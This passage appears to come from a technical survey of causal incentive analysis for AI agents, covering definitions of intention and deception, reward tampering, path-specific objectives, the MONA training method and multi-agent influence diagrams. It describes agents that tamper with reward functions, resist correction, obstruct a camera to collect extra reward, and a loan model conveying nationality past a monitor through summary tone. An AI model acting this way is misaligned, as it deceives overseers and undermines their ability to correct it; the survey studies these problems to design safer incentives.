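Among more recent work that looks for intention in other ways, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) comes closest to a counterfactual test. It describes a method for examining a recorded run of an autonomous agent. The method first computes an "intention quotient" and a measure of the agent's agency in that run. If the agency is high enough but the evidence is inconclusive, it generates and analyses similar scenarios until it can reach a conclusion or hits a preset limit. These scenarios vary the circumstances in which the agent acted, whereas Ward and colleagues hold an outcome fixed.

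*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) introduces a Deceptive Intention Score and a Deceptive Behavior Score for language models. The two scores are positively correlated, and most of the models tested were more deceptive on more complex tasks. We cannot tell from this correlation which outcome a model would stop pursuing if that outcome were already certain. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) uses "hidden intentions" for covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's outputs, and finds all ten of its categories in publicly available models. A pattern can count as an intention in this sense without any test of what the model would do if the outcome were guaranteed.

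Researchers also disagree about whether an agent needs a model of the world to have intentions. "Model-free" reinforcement learning agents learn which actions earn reward without learning to predict their consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still have intentions, while conceding that this seems contradictory. The belief-based definition is hard to apply to these agents because they have no causal model. The behavioural definition still applies, although an experimenter might have to retrain the agent in the altered environment to see whether its policy changes.

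### Deception

In 2023, Ward, Everitt and two co-authors used a similar notion of intention to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ is false. The first condition excludes cases where an agent misleads by accident. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition but judges intent by the designers' reasons rather than the system's, so an outcome is intentional if they chose the algorithm's architecture in order to cause it.

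Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and gains 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T attacks if and only if S retreats.

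S does best by always defending, which yields 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest policy of retreating when weak yields 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would yield 3, so S defends when weak to prevent an attack. When S is weak and defends, T holds back just as it would if it had seen that S was strong, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on φ, and S therefore does not believe that it is strong. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T whenever S is weak.

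An agent can intentionally influence someone without deceiving them. In the second game, T bets on a number that only S can see, and S usually gains if T bets correctly. When S reports the number honestly, it intentionally causes T's bet but gives T no false belief. In one case out of ten, S could gain more from a particular wrong bet, and reporting the wrong number to cause that bet is deceptive. An instrumental control incentive on T's decision would not distinguish the honest report from the false one.

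Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the definition in such small games. It goes through every setting of the noise and computes whether S intends T's decision, what each agent believes and whether φ is true. They note that this may become intractable in larger, more realistic problems, where a program might have to sample the settings instead.

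## Changing an objective to remove the incentive

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) depends on the objective as well as the environment, so a designer can sometimes remove one by changing what the agent maximises. The path criterion suggests a procedure:

1. Draw the causal influence diagram and choose the variables that the agent should have no reason to influence.
2. For each such variable X, look for a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node.
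3. Cut the path, either between D and X or between X and the utility node.
4. Apply the criterion to the new graph to see which incentives remain, including those that make the agent useful.

The designer of a recommender cannot stop posts from affecting what people think, and so cannot cut the path between D and X. But the designer chooses the objective, so most proposals cut the path closer to the utility node.

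### Rewarding predicted clicks

In the content recommender, the unwanted path is posts to show → influenced user opinions → clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Two arrows lead into the new utility node:

- posts to show → predicted clicks
- model of user opinions → predicted clicks

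Posts still change opinions, but no arrow leaves "influenced user opinions" any more. No path now runs from posts through those opinions to utility, so no model with this graph has an ICI on them. The direct arrow from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has a reason to find posts that suit the user.

In the original numerical example, expected clicks were 0.3 − 0.1D + 0.5O, where D = 1 means provocative posts and O = 1 means a polarised user. Suppose that 10% of users are polarised when they arrive and that apolitical posts leave this share unchanged. A model of how these original users click predicts 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 clicks for a provocative post and 0.35 for an apolitical one. The recommender therefore switches to apolitical posts, and the company gets 0.35 real clicks per post instead of 0.50.

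This only works if the click model predicts what the original user would click. Suppose the company trains it on records of people who had already seen a long run of one kind of post. Sixty percent of those who saw provocative posts were polarised by the time they clicked. The model therefore predicts 0.50 clicks for provocative posts and 0.35 for apolitical ones, and the recommender goes back to polarising its users.

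If the company freezes this faulty model, there is still no path through current users' real opinions. The recommender polarises them anyway, because the predictions already include the extra clicks that past polarisation produced. If the company keeps retraining the model on the recommender's own users, the path returns: posts → influenced opinions → click records → click model → later predicted clicks.

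Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually, which excludes the effect of earlier posts in the same series. This method does not settle who "the original user" is, since someone who has used a platform for years may hold opinions that the platform helped to form.

### Tampering with the reward function

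In reinforcement learning, a computer program usually calculates the agent's reward, and a capable agent might be able to alter that program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem with causal influence diagrams. Let Sₜ be the state of the environment at time t, Aₜ the agent's action and Θₜ the parameters of the reward function that is running at that time. The reward is Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The action A₁ can affect the next reward along two paths:

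- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, where the agent earns reward by changing the environment;
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, where it earns reward by changing the reward function.

One example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Passing a tile that represents the user corrects both values. Two other tiles let the agent flip the values itself. An optimal reinforcement learning agent makes both values positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

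*Current-reward-function optimisation* cuts the path through Θ₂. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, the agent predicts future states and evaluates them all with the reward function it has now. Its objective changes from

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

where both sums run over the times t after k. The action at time k comes too late to affect Θₖ, and later reward functions no longer enter the objective.

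However, a longer path remains: A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The reward function at time 2 determines what the agent will pursue then, which affects states that the agent cares about now. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to prevent changes to its present reward function, even by its user. In the grid, it avoids the user's tile and keeps gathering rocks.

Everitt and colleagues remove this path as well by making the agent plan as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid correction, and in the grid it ends up gathering diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Its plans can be wasteful too, because it may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them after a correction.

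Even this version assumes that later reward functions are not used to evaluate future states and that they affect the environment only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if other parties can inspect the reward function, because the agent could then gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Other problems remain even if both assumptions hold. The agent can leave the reward function alone and feed its sensors misleading input, for example by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. This uses a different path, from the action through the relationship between state and observation to the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its raw observations, but the reward function must then be able to interpret those beliefs. Removing the incentive to tamper also doesn't improve a badly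 chosen reward function. The conclusions about the grid concern optimal agents, and Everitt and colleagues leave turning the designs into practical algorithms and testing them to future work.

### Path-specific objectives

Rewarding predicted clicks and optimising the current reward function both replace a variable that the agent can influence with a value that it cannot. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this into a general method.

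A variable is called *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A user's political views are delicate because it may be unethical to rank them. The program that computes the reward is delicate because an altered program might no longer penalise the alteration. A market price can be delicate because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

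Let Z stand for the delicate variables, a for an action the agent is considering and ā for a default action. The path-specific objective is

U_{a, Z_ā}(ε),

apart from a constant that does not affect the choice. This is the utility if the agent does a but Z takes the values it would have had under ā, with the same noise ε. The definition of an ICI uses the same kind of nested counterfactual to detect an incentive. Here the agent maximises it.

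The objective can be computed in five steps:

1. Choose the delicate variables.
2. Choose a default action or policy, and assume a policy for the agent's own later decisions.
3. Estimate how the delicate variables would develop under the default.
4. For each candidate action, hold the delicate variables at those estimates, let everything else respond to the action, and calculate utility.
5. Train the agent to maximise the result.

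Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trustworthy policy the most principled way to do the third step. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its present value. A poor estimate makes the objective less accurate but does not bring back the incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. This tolerance for poor estimates matters because experiments generally cannot identify these effects over more than one time step, although a simulator can.

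In the original recommender, with apolitical posts as the default, provocative posts score 0.25 and apolitical posts 0.35. The recommender therefore chooses apolitical posts, as it did with predicted clicks.

The choice of default can change which posts a recommender shows. In one example from the previous section, users click on provocative posts half the time whatever their opinions, but on apolitical posts 80% of the time if polarised and 20% if not. With apolitical posts as the default, provocative posts score 0.50 and apolitical ones 0.26, so the recommender shows provocative posts. With provocative posts as the default, apolitical posts score 0.56 and provocative ones still score 0.50, so it shows apolitical posts. The recommender has no ICI on opinion in either case.

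Several earlier proposals turn out to be path-specific objectives, or close to them:

| Proposal | Delicate variable | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | The user's opinions | A model of the user's preferences, frozen in advance |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The future reward function | The present reward function |
| Counterfactual reward function | The future reward function | The one that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy |
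| Decoupled approval | The process that generates rewards | Its feedback on a separately sampled action |
| Context swapping | The population of users | Users from another copy of the environment |

Context swapping only weakens the incentive, because each recommender eventually returns to users it has already influenced. In 2016, Jessica Taylor described, mostly for single decisions, the general idea of maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through one channel. The 2022 paper extends the idea to decisions over many time steps, where delicate variables interact with the rest of the environment.

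Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method in a toy problem where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1. Taking the short path earns 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates each action as if the person would stay where they are. In that evaluation, pushing the person doesn't clear the short path, so the agent takes the long one.

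If the person falls into the river for some other reason, that becomes the current position, and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, compared with 1 without random actions and 10 for the ordinary agent. They also calculated a score, not used in training, that subtracts 11 for barging. On this score, the ordinary agent got −1, and the path-specific agent got 1 without random actions and 0.9 with them.

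### Influence without an incentive

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent with no incentive to influence X may still influence it. For example, a recommender may still polarise users as a side effect of showing them posts they like. Impact incentives cover this kind of effect.

Sometimes the redesign makes matters worse. Suppose expected clicks are 0.3 + 0.1D − 0.3O, so polarised users click much less. Provocative posts still polarise 60% of users and apolitical posts 10%. An ordinary recommender gets 0.22 clicks from provocative posts and 0.27 from apolitical ones, so it shows apolitical posts because polarisation would lose it clicks. A path-specific objective with apolitical posts as the default ignores the clicks lost to the extra polarisation. It scores provocative posts at 0.37 and apolitical ones at 0.27, so the recommender now shows provocative posts, which polarise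 more users and get fewer real clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that they want an agent that does not use delicate variables as a means to an end, and that they never aimed to keep those variables constant. They make explicit that safety also requires a variable to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but delicate variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

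The paper suggests that stability may be a reasonable assumption for an isolated reward program and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. The case is stronger for the reward program, because an agent with no reason to alter isolated code will rarely do so by chance, whereas a recommender has to show people content that may affect their opinions. The paper acknowledges that stability is hard to prove and that its degree has to be judged empirically.

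The second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues examines a case without stability. It uses a simulation that David Krueger and two co-authors built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations return more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Training periodically replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence, and changed the score that determines which recommenders are kept.

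Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed at much the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when recommendations were completely random. Accurate recommenders cause faster drift because they show users the same topics more often. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the incentive contributed to the drift, but also shows that removing it does not make this environment safe.

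An impact penalty on opinions could limit the influence itself, but, like the groundwater penalty, it would bring back an incentive to control those opinions.

### MONA and longer plans

Path-specific objectives require the designer to say in advance which variables are delicate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method without this requirement, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn high reward in a way its designers would not want.

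An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action for its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. Under MONA, training at step i maximises only

r^I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r^A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step without seeing how it turns out.

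The paper draws a causal influence diagram for each method and applies the path criterion. Under ordinary training, an action can affect every later state, and the reward from each of those states counts towards the agent's utility. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so no path runs from the action through a later state to a utility node. The theorem also lists incentives that each agent "has", but the criterion shows only that the graph admits them.

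Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The comparison covered ten runs of each method.

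In the loan application experiment, the model summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the right decision always matches the applicant's nationality, but matches the balance of income and expenses only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model did better than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor detected almost nothing. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the stated nationality, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch made little difference to its performance.

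The loan result does not show that the monitor caused the model to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the model still hid it in the summary. They think the model was inclined not to mention nationality even before this training.

An agent in a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each of two blocks it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode if it detects a block going in. The agent can push in both blocks if it first uses one to obstruct the camera. Agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in a single block as intended. When the approval signal was noisy, the agent needed to look further ahead to perform well.

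The researchers also built an auction environment, but ordinary training there did not produce the collusion they expected, so they could not use the environment to test whether MONA prevents collusion.

MONA can fail in the same way as a click model trained on users whom earlier posts have already changed. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then based the approval on how good that decision was. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Because approval now depended on what happened after the action, there was again a path from the summary through the later decision to the agent's utility. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise basing approval on whether a step looks good to the overseer, without using its real consequences. An overseer who calculated approval from the final outcome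 would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

Even correctly designed approval leaves an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement within a single step. MONA does not, for example, prevent a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, or a model from writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The objection about remaining influence also applies, because an agent can accidentally prepare a multi-step hack if the preparation earns approval. The MONA paper considers this much less dangerous than a search for such hacks, but could not prove that MONA rules them out.

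How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. The paper proves that with ideal approval, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original task. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the resulting policy earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. In practice, overseers will miss some good plans. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. Human overseers would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had difficulty producing it. For the systems of early 2025, the paper recommends closer monitoring instead. It suggests MONA for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

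## Several decisions and several agents

The path criterion is a theorem about diagrams with one decision node. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) is defined by comparing U with U_{X_d}, and neither has a value until every variable except the decision has a function. A second decision node has no function until an agent picks a rule for it, and the best rule may depend on the rule at the first decision. The completeness proof also needs a single decision, because it relies on a free choice of functions for all the other nodes. The rule at a second decision cannot be chosen freely, because an agent picks it to maximise its own utility.

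A single decision can still represent the output of a predictor, like the predicted grade in the admissions example, or the choice of a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how to merge a bandit's rounds into one. It starts with a graph of two rounds, in which the rule for the second round depends on the option and reward of the first. It then removes the first option and reward, keeps their influence as a direct arrow, and merges the matching nodes of the two rounds, leaving a graph with one choice and one reward.

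The decision can be the choice of a whole policy. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the previous state and action. If the modeller makes the policy the decision node, the individual actions become structure nodes, each determined by the policy and the current state.

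### Two reductions and their costs

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision analysis to a problem with several decisions. One is to assume that every decision except one follows a fixed policy. The other is to treat the choice of a policy for all the decisions as a single decision.

Holding the other policies constant ignores that they would adapt. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing to either, and the price is fixed at 4.5. An owner who doesn't know whether the car is good values it at 4 and offers it for sale. The buyer values it at 5 and accepts.

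If the owner can now inspect the car first and the buyer's policy stays fixed, the owner keeps a good car and sells a bad one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 6.25. But a buyer who knows about the inspection will realise that only bad cars are for sale and refuse to buy. The owner then expects 4, compared with 4.5 from selling without an inspection. The inspection therefore lowers the owner's expected utility by 0.5, whereas an analysis that holds the buyer's policy fixed predicts a gain of 1.75.

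The same difficulty affects most incentive concepts, because their definitions depend on what would happen if the agent had more information or more control. Response incentives are an exception, since they are defined with policies held fixed during the intervention.

Treating the whole policy as one decision works only if there is a single agent, and it doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to. If a recommender chooses a thousand posts, the analysis may show that its policy affects clicks through users' opinions, but not whether it does so with the first post or the last. A policy node can also mislead readers. In earlier work on how learning algorithms react when a human overrides their actions, the diagram had an information link from the overriding scheme to the policy. Kenton and colleagues point out that readers could take this link to mean the agent sees each override before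 it acts.

### The combination lock

Carey's thesis keeps the decisions separate and analyzes the incentives at one of them, given the policies at the others. Its example is a lock with two wheels and the combination 9-9. The agent makes two decisions, D₁ and D₂, each a digit from 0 to 9, which set the wheel positions S₁ and S₂. Utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise.

If D₁ is 9, the only optimal choice for D₂ is also 9. Utility would fall from 1 to 0 if S₂ took the value it would have under any other choice, so there is an ICI on S₂ at the second decision. If D₁ is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does with the second wheel, so there is no ICI.

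The answer therefore depends on which policies for the other decisions count. Carey defines four versions of each incentive.

| The incentive must be present at D₂ under | Name | Does the lock have it? |
|---|---|---|
| every policy | A-pre-optimal | no |
| every optimal policy | A-optimal | yes |
| at least one optimal policy | E-optimal | yes |
| at least one policy | E-pre-optimal | yes |

Each version implies all those below it. The two "pre-optimal" versions are useful for an agent that is still learning and may follow a bad policy elsewhere. The A-optimal version is closest to the original definition, which also requires every optimal policy to have the property.

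We can rule out all four incentives on X at a chosen decision by treating the other decisions as structure nodes and applying the usual test. If no directed path runs from the chosen decision through X to a utility node, no model with that graph has any of the four. This works because an agent's rule at another decision is one of the functions a structure node could have.

If there is a path, the answer depends on which of the four versions we use. A path is enough for the two "at least one" versions. To show this, we can reuse the model in which each node on the path copies the one before it, and let any later decisions on the path copy what they observe. This policy earns the maximum utility of 1, so it is optimal, and there is an ICI on X under it. The "every policy" version requires a path that avoids all the other decisions, because otherwise the agent could cut off the effect by ignoring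 its observations at those decisions.

The A-optimal version is harder because lying on a suitable path does not guarantee an ICI. Suppose an agent writes itself a note X at its first decision and reads it before the second. Only the second decision affects utility, so the graph is D₁ → X → D₂ → U, and X lies on a suitable path. But the agent can always choose the best second action without using the note. Some optimal policy therefore gains nothing through X, and no model with this graph has an A-optimal ICI on the note.

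Now suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss before it writes the note, and earns 1 for naming the result at the second decision, when it can see only the note. Every optimal policy uses the note, so there is an A-optimal ICI on it. An exact criterion would have to distinguish these two graphs, which means working out what the agent needs to learn from its observations at a later decision.

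### Sufficient recall and value of information

In the coin example, a tick could stand for heads and a cross for tails, or the reverse. The best way to write the note depends on how the agent will read it, and vice versa. An agent has *sufficient recall* if there is no circular dependence of this kind among its decisions.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact definition of sufficient recall, building on work by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. The definition uses a graph with an arrow from one decision rule to another if a change in the first can change which version of the second is optimal. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rules form no cycle. An agent that remembers all its earlier decisions and observations always meets this condition.

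One can find these arrows from the graph alone. To test whether the rule at D₁ matters for D₂, one adds a parent to D₁ that represents its rule. The rule matters if this node is not d-separated from the agent's utility nodes downstream of D₂, given D₂ and its observations. In the coin example, D₁ is a collider between its rule and the coin. The agent observes the note, a descendant of D₁, and this opens the path rule → D₁ ← coin → utility, so the rule for writing the note matters for reading it.

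Everitt and colleagues report a complete criterion for value of information in diagrams with one agent, several decisions and sufficient recall, which Chris van Merwijk and co-authors published in 2022. Without sufficient recall, there are only partial results. Carey, Lee and Evans proved that some conditions of a proposed criterion for this case are necessary, but left open whether the others are.

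These theorems are about value of information and do not show when an ICI exists. Nobody appears to have published a sound and complete criterion for the A-optimal ICI. More recent modelling work has had other aims. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend structural causal influence models to recurring decisions, such as how much of one's income to spend each year. They show how to split such a model into parts and solve the later parts first. Their listed contributions concern composing and solving models for a single agent, and they leave models with several agents to future work.

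### Agents that adapt to one another

In 2003, Koller and Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams*, in which each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent. Hammond and colleagues give the arrows a causal meaning and call the result a *causal game*. A causal game with structural functions and independent noise is a *structural causal game*, which also supports counterfactuals.

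With several agents, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others, so "optimal" needs a new definition. The usual choice is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, and an ICI may be present in one but not in another.

Hammond and colleagues use a job market as an example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job. The worker gains 5 from an offer, and loses 1 from going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

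Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. If the firm knows nothing more about an applicant, hiring gives it 0.5 on average and rejecting gives −0.5. There are at least two equilibria:

- The firm hires everyone and nobody goes to university. Education does not affect the offer, so there is no ICI on the offer at the worker's decision.
- The firm hires only graduates and everybody goes to university. A hard worker gets 4. With the same education but the offer that a non-graduate would receive, the worker would get −1, so there is an ICI on the offer.

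The graph and the numbers are the same in both cases. If the analyst fixes the firm's policy, as in the first reduction, they could get either answer, depending on which policy they choose. Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest asking causal questions about every equilibrium or at least one, much as Carey does with optimal policies.

### The actor and the critic

Several agents can also be parts of one AI system. In *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a version with one step. The critic produces a list of scores Q, and the actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S and, through it, the reward R. The actor's utility Y is the score for its chosen action, and the critic's utility W is −(R − Y)², so the critic does best when its score matches the reward. The arrows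 are

- A → S → R → W;
- A → Y and Q → Y;
- Y → W.

The only path from the actor's decision to its own utility is A → Y, and the critic's path is Q → Y → W. The state and the reward are on neither path, so under the single-decision criterion, neither agent has an ICI on them.

But the whole system does learn to seek reward. Suppose turning left leads to a reward of 1 and turning right leads to a reward of 0. The critic learns to score left at 1 and right at 0, and the actor turns left. If the designers swap the rewards and continue training, the critic reverses its scores and the actor starts turning right. If the critic's scores had stayed the same, the actor would have kept turning left. The actor behaves as if it wanted to control the state because the critic adapts to how the state produces reward.

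The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019 as an objection to incentive analysis. He described a seemingly reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system in which the actor is not an agent. The diagram implies that the system has no ICI on the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues answer that the correct detailed diagram has two agents, so the single-agent definition does not apply to it. They also offer a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and treats the system as one agent with the reward as its utility. In that diagram, the state and the reward both meet the ICI criterion, as expected.

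The coarse diagram gives the right result, but an analyst has to know to use it. A concept for several agents would need to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and Kenton and colleagues do not provide one.

### Mechanism nodes

An ordinary influence diagram does not show that the critic adapts. Hammond and colleagues add a *mechanism node* for every variable, with an arrow from the mechanism to the variable. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule, and any other variable's mechanism determines how that variable depends on its parents. Arrows between mechanisms show which rules adapt to which features of the environment. These arrows can form cycles, for example when two agents adapt to each other.

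Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the ground is icy, so the mouse's position X matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

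If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. The mechanism of U therefore has an arrow to the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism of X also has one, because the mouse would switch if the ice usually carried it the wrong way.

The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can learn about it before settling on a rule. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on its rule, the mouse still goes right. Hammond and colleagues call this a *post-policy* intervention. They call a change that agents can take into account when they choose their rules a *pre-policy* intervention. Their case study is a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Insurers would know about the ban before setting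 their prices, so an assessment of its effects has to allow for changes in their pricing rules.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to intermediate cases, in which some agents know about an intervention and others do not.

In the mechanism graph for the actor-critic system, the state's mechanism has an arrow to the critic's rule, which has an arrow to the actor's rule. The state's mechanism has no direct arrow to the actor's rule, so changes in the environment reach the actor through the critic.

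### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

Mechanism nodes also offer a way to check which variables belong in a diagram as decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Their procedure tests for this:

1. Hold every variable and mechanism fixed except two. Change one of the two and see whether the other responds. Repeating this for all pairs gives the arrows.
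2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, make the children of W ignore W. Check whether V's mechanism still responds to W's.
3. Make the children of V ignore V. Check whether V's mechanism stops responding.
4. If the answer is yes both times, label V a decision and W a utility. Assign decisions and utilities that are linked in this way to the same agent.

Step 2 separates what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position is not a utility. The mouse would still adapt to changes in what determines U, because U has no children to cut off. Step 3 checks that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If the choice had no effect on the mouse's position, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule.

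The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, including in situations that rarely arise, and must not switch between equally good rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable any deterministic function of its parents, and agents must be able to learn about these changes. Each agent's decisions must connect to its own utilities, and separate agents must not share a utility. For example, if a robot and a human both pursue the human's preferences, the procedure labels them as one agent.

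The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By this definition, the thermostat is an agent only when the system includes its design process. Likewise, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

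### When the single-decision criterion still applies

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is unreliable if any mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. Their example is the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks, with a click model trained on data from users whom earlier posts have influenced. The mechanism for influenced opinions then has an arrow to the mechanism for predicted clicks, which has an arrow to the recommender's decision rule. The recommender adapts to how its posts influence people, although its ordinary diagram has no path through their opinions. A click model built without such data could have the same ordinary diagram, but there would be no arrow from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks.

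This condition is not enough for the actor-critic system, where only decision rules adapt but one of them is the critic's. Everitt and colleagues cover both cases by saying that the single-decision criterion is valid if no other mechanism adapts to the relevant intervention.

When other agents do adapt, an agent can influence a variable even if no directed path leads to it from the agent's decision. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which the first agent's decision A affects only the second agent's utility, and the second agent's decision B affects the first agent's utility. No directed path leads from A to the first agent's utility, but if the second agent adapts to the rule for A, the first agent can gain by choosing a rule that leads the second agent to make a more favorable choice of B. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* studies a related advantage that an agent gets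 by committing to a policy before the game begins.

Carey also expects a multi-agent criterion to be stricter than the current one in some cases. If a modeller knows that part of the environment is a rival playing an equilibrium policy, that part cannot behave in every way a structure node could, so some incentives that the single-agent graph admits might be impossible. No complete ICI criterion for several agents appears to exist yet.

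## Whether the graph describes the world correctly

The path criterion assumes, but cannot test, that two variables with no arrow between them do not directly affect each other. If a modeller deletes the arrow from posts to influenced user opinions in the recommender's diagram, no path runs from the decision to those opinions. The criterion then rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on them, although the real recommender may still polarise its users to get clicks. Deleting the arrow from opinions to clicks has the same result.

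### Missing and extra arrows

An extra arrow can make an incentive appear where none exists, but it cannot hide a real one. A reversed arrow can hide a real incentive because the true arrow is then missing from the graph.

If the criterion has ruled out an ICI on X, a designer can work out which missing arrow would overturn that result.

- If X affects utility but the decision does not reach X, one missing arrow is enough. It would run from the decision or one of its descendants to X or one of X's ancestors.
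- If the decision reaches X but X does not affect utility, one is again enough. It would run from X or one of its descendants to a utility node or one of that node's ancestors.
- If the decision does not reach X and X does not affect utility, at least two arrows must be missing.

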